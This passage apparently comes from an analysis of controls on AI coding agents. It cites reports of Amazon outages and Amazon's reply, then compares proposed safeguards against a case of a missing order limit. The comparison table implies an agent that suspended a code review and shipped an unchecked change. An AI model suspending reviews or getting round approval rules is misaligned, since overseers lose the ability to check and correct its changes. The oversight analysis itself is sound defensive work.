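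Business lost to competitors is also hard to recover. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports that Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March 2026 and a further 6.3 million on 5 March. It says engineers on the affected systems then needed additional approvals for 90 days. Some reports blamed AI coding tools. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon replied that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools.

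Stolen passwords and published customer data can't be made secret again, and deleted data can be recovered only if there is a backup. A control against such harms has to act before the irreversible step. The ordering company could hold an unusual burst of orders for ten minutes before charging the customer or shipping anything. That would give a person time to cancel them, but genuine large customers would sometimes have to wait.

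### The proposals applied to the order limit

| Proposal | What it would add | Would it reveal the missing value? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent accounts | The record would show that an agent wrote the change | No |
| Approval only from listed people | A listed person's account approved the change | Only if that person checked the production settings |
| Only people can change protection rules | The agent couldn't have suspended the review | No |
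| Decision recorded where agents can't | A person accepted this revision | Only if that person checked the production settings |
| Agentic Process Evidence | The logs would show which settings the agent had looked at and tested | Only if a person or policy looked for this |
| Soei | A test ran after the agent's last edit | No, the change would count as checked |
| Assurance Spine | The pipeline would enforce the company's evidence requirements | Yes, if they included a test with production settings |
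| Staged release with automatic rollback | Fewer customers would receive a faulty version at first | Only if a script ran out of control during an early stage, and the previous version had no limit either |
| Test orders after deployment | The service would accept the 101st order and set off an alert | Yes, within minutes |
| Limit in the database | The database would refuse the 101st order | Not by itself, but it would prevent the flood of orders |
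| Delay before payment and shipping | A person could cancel a burst of orders | Possibly, once a burst had occurred |
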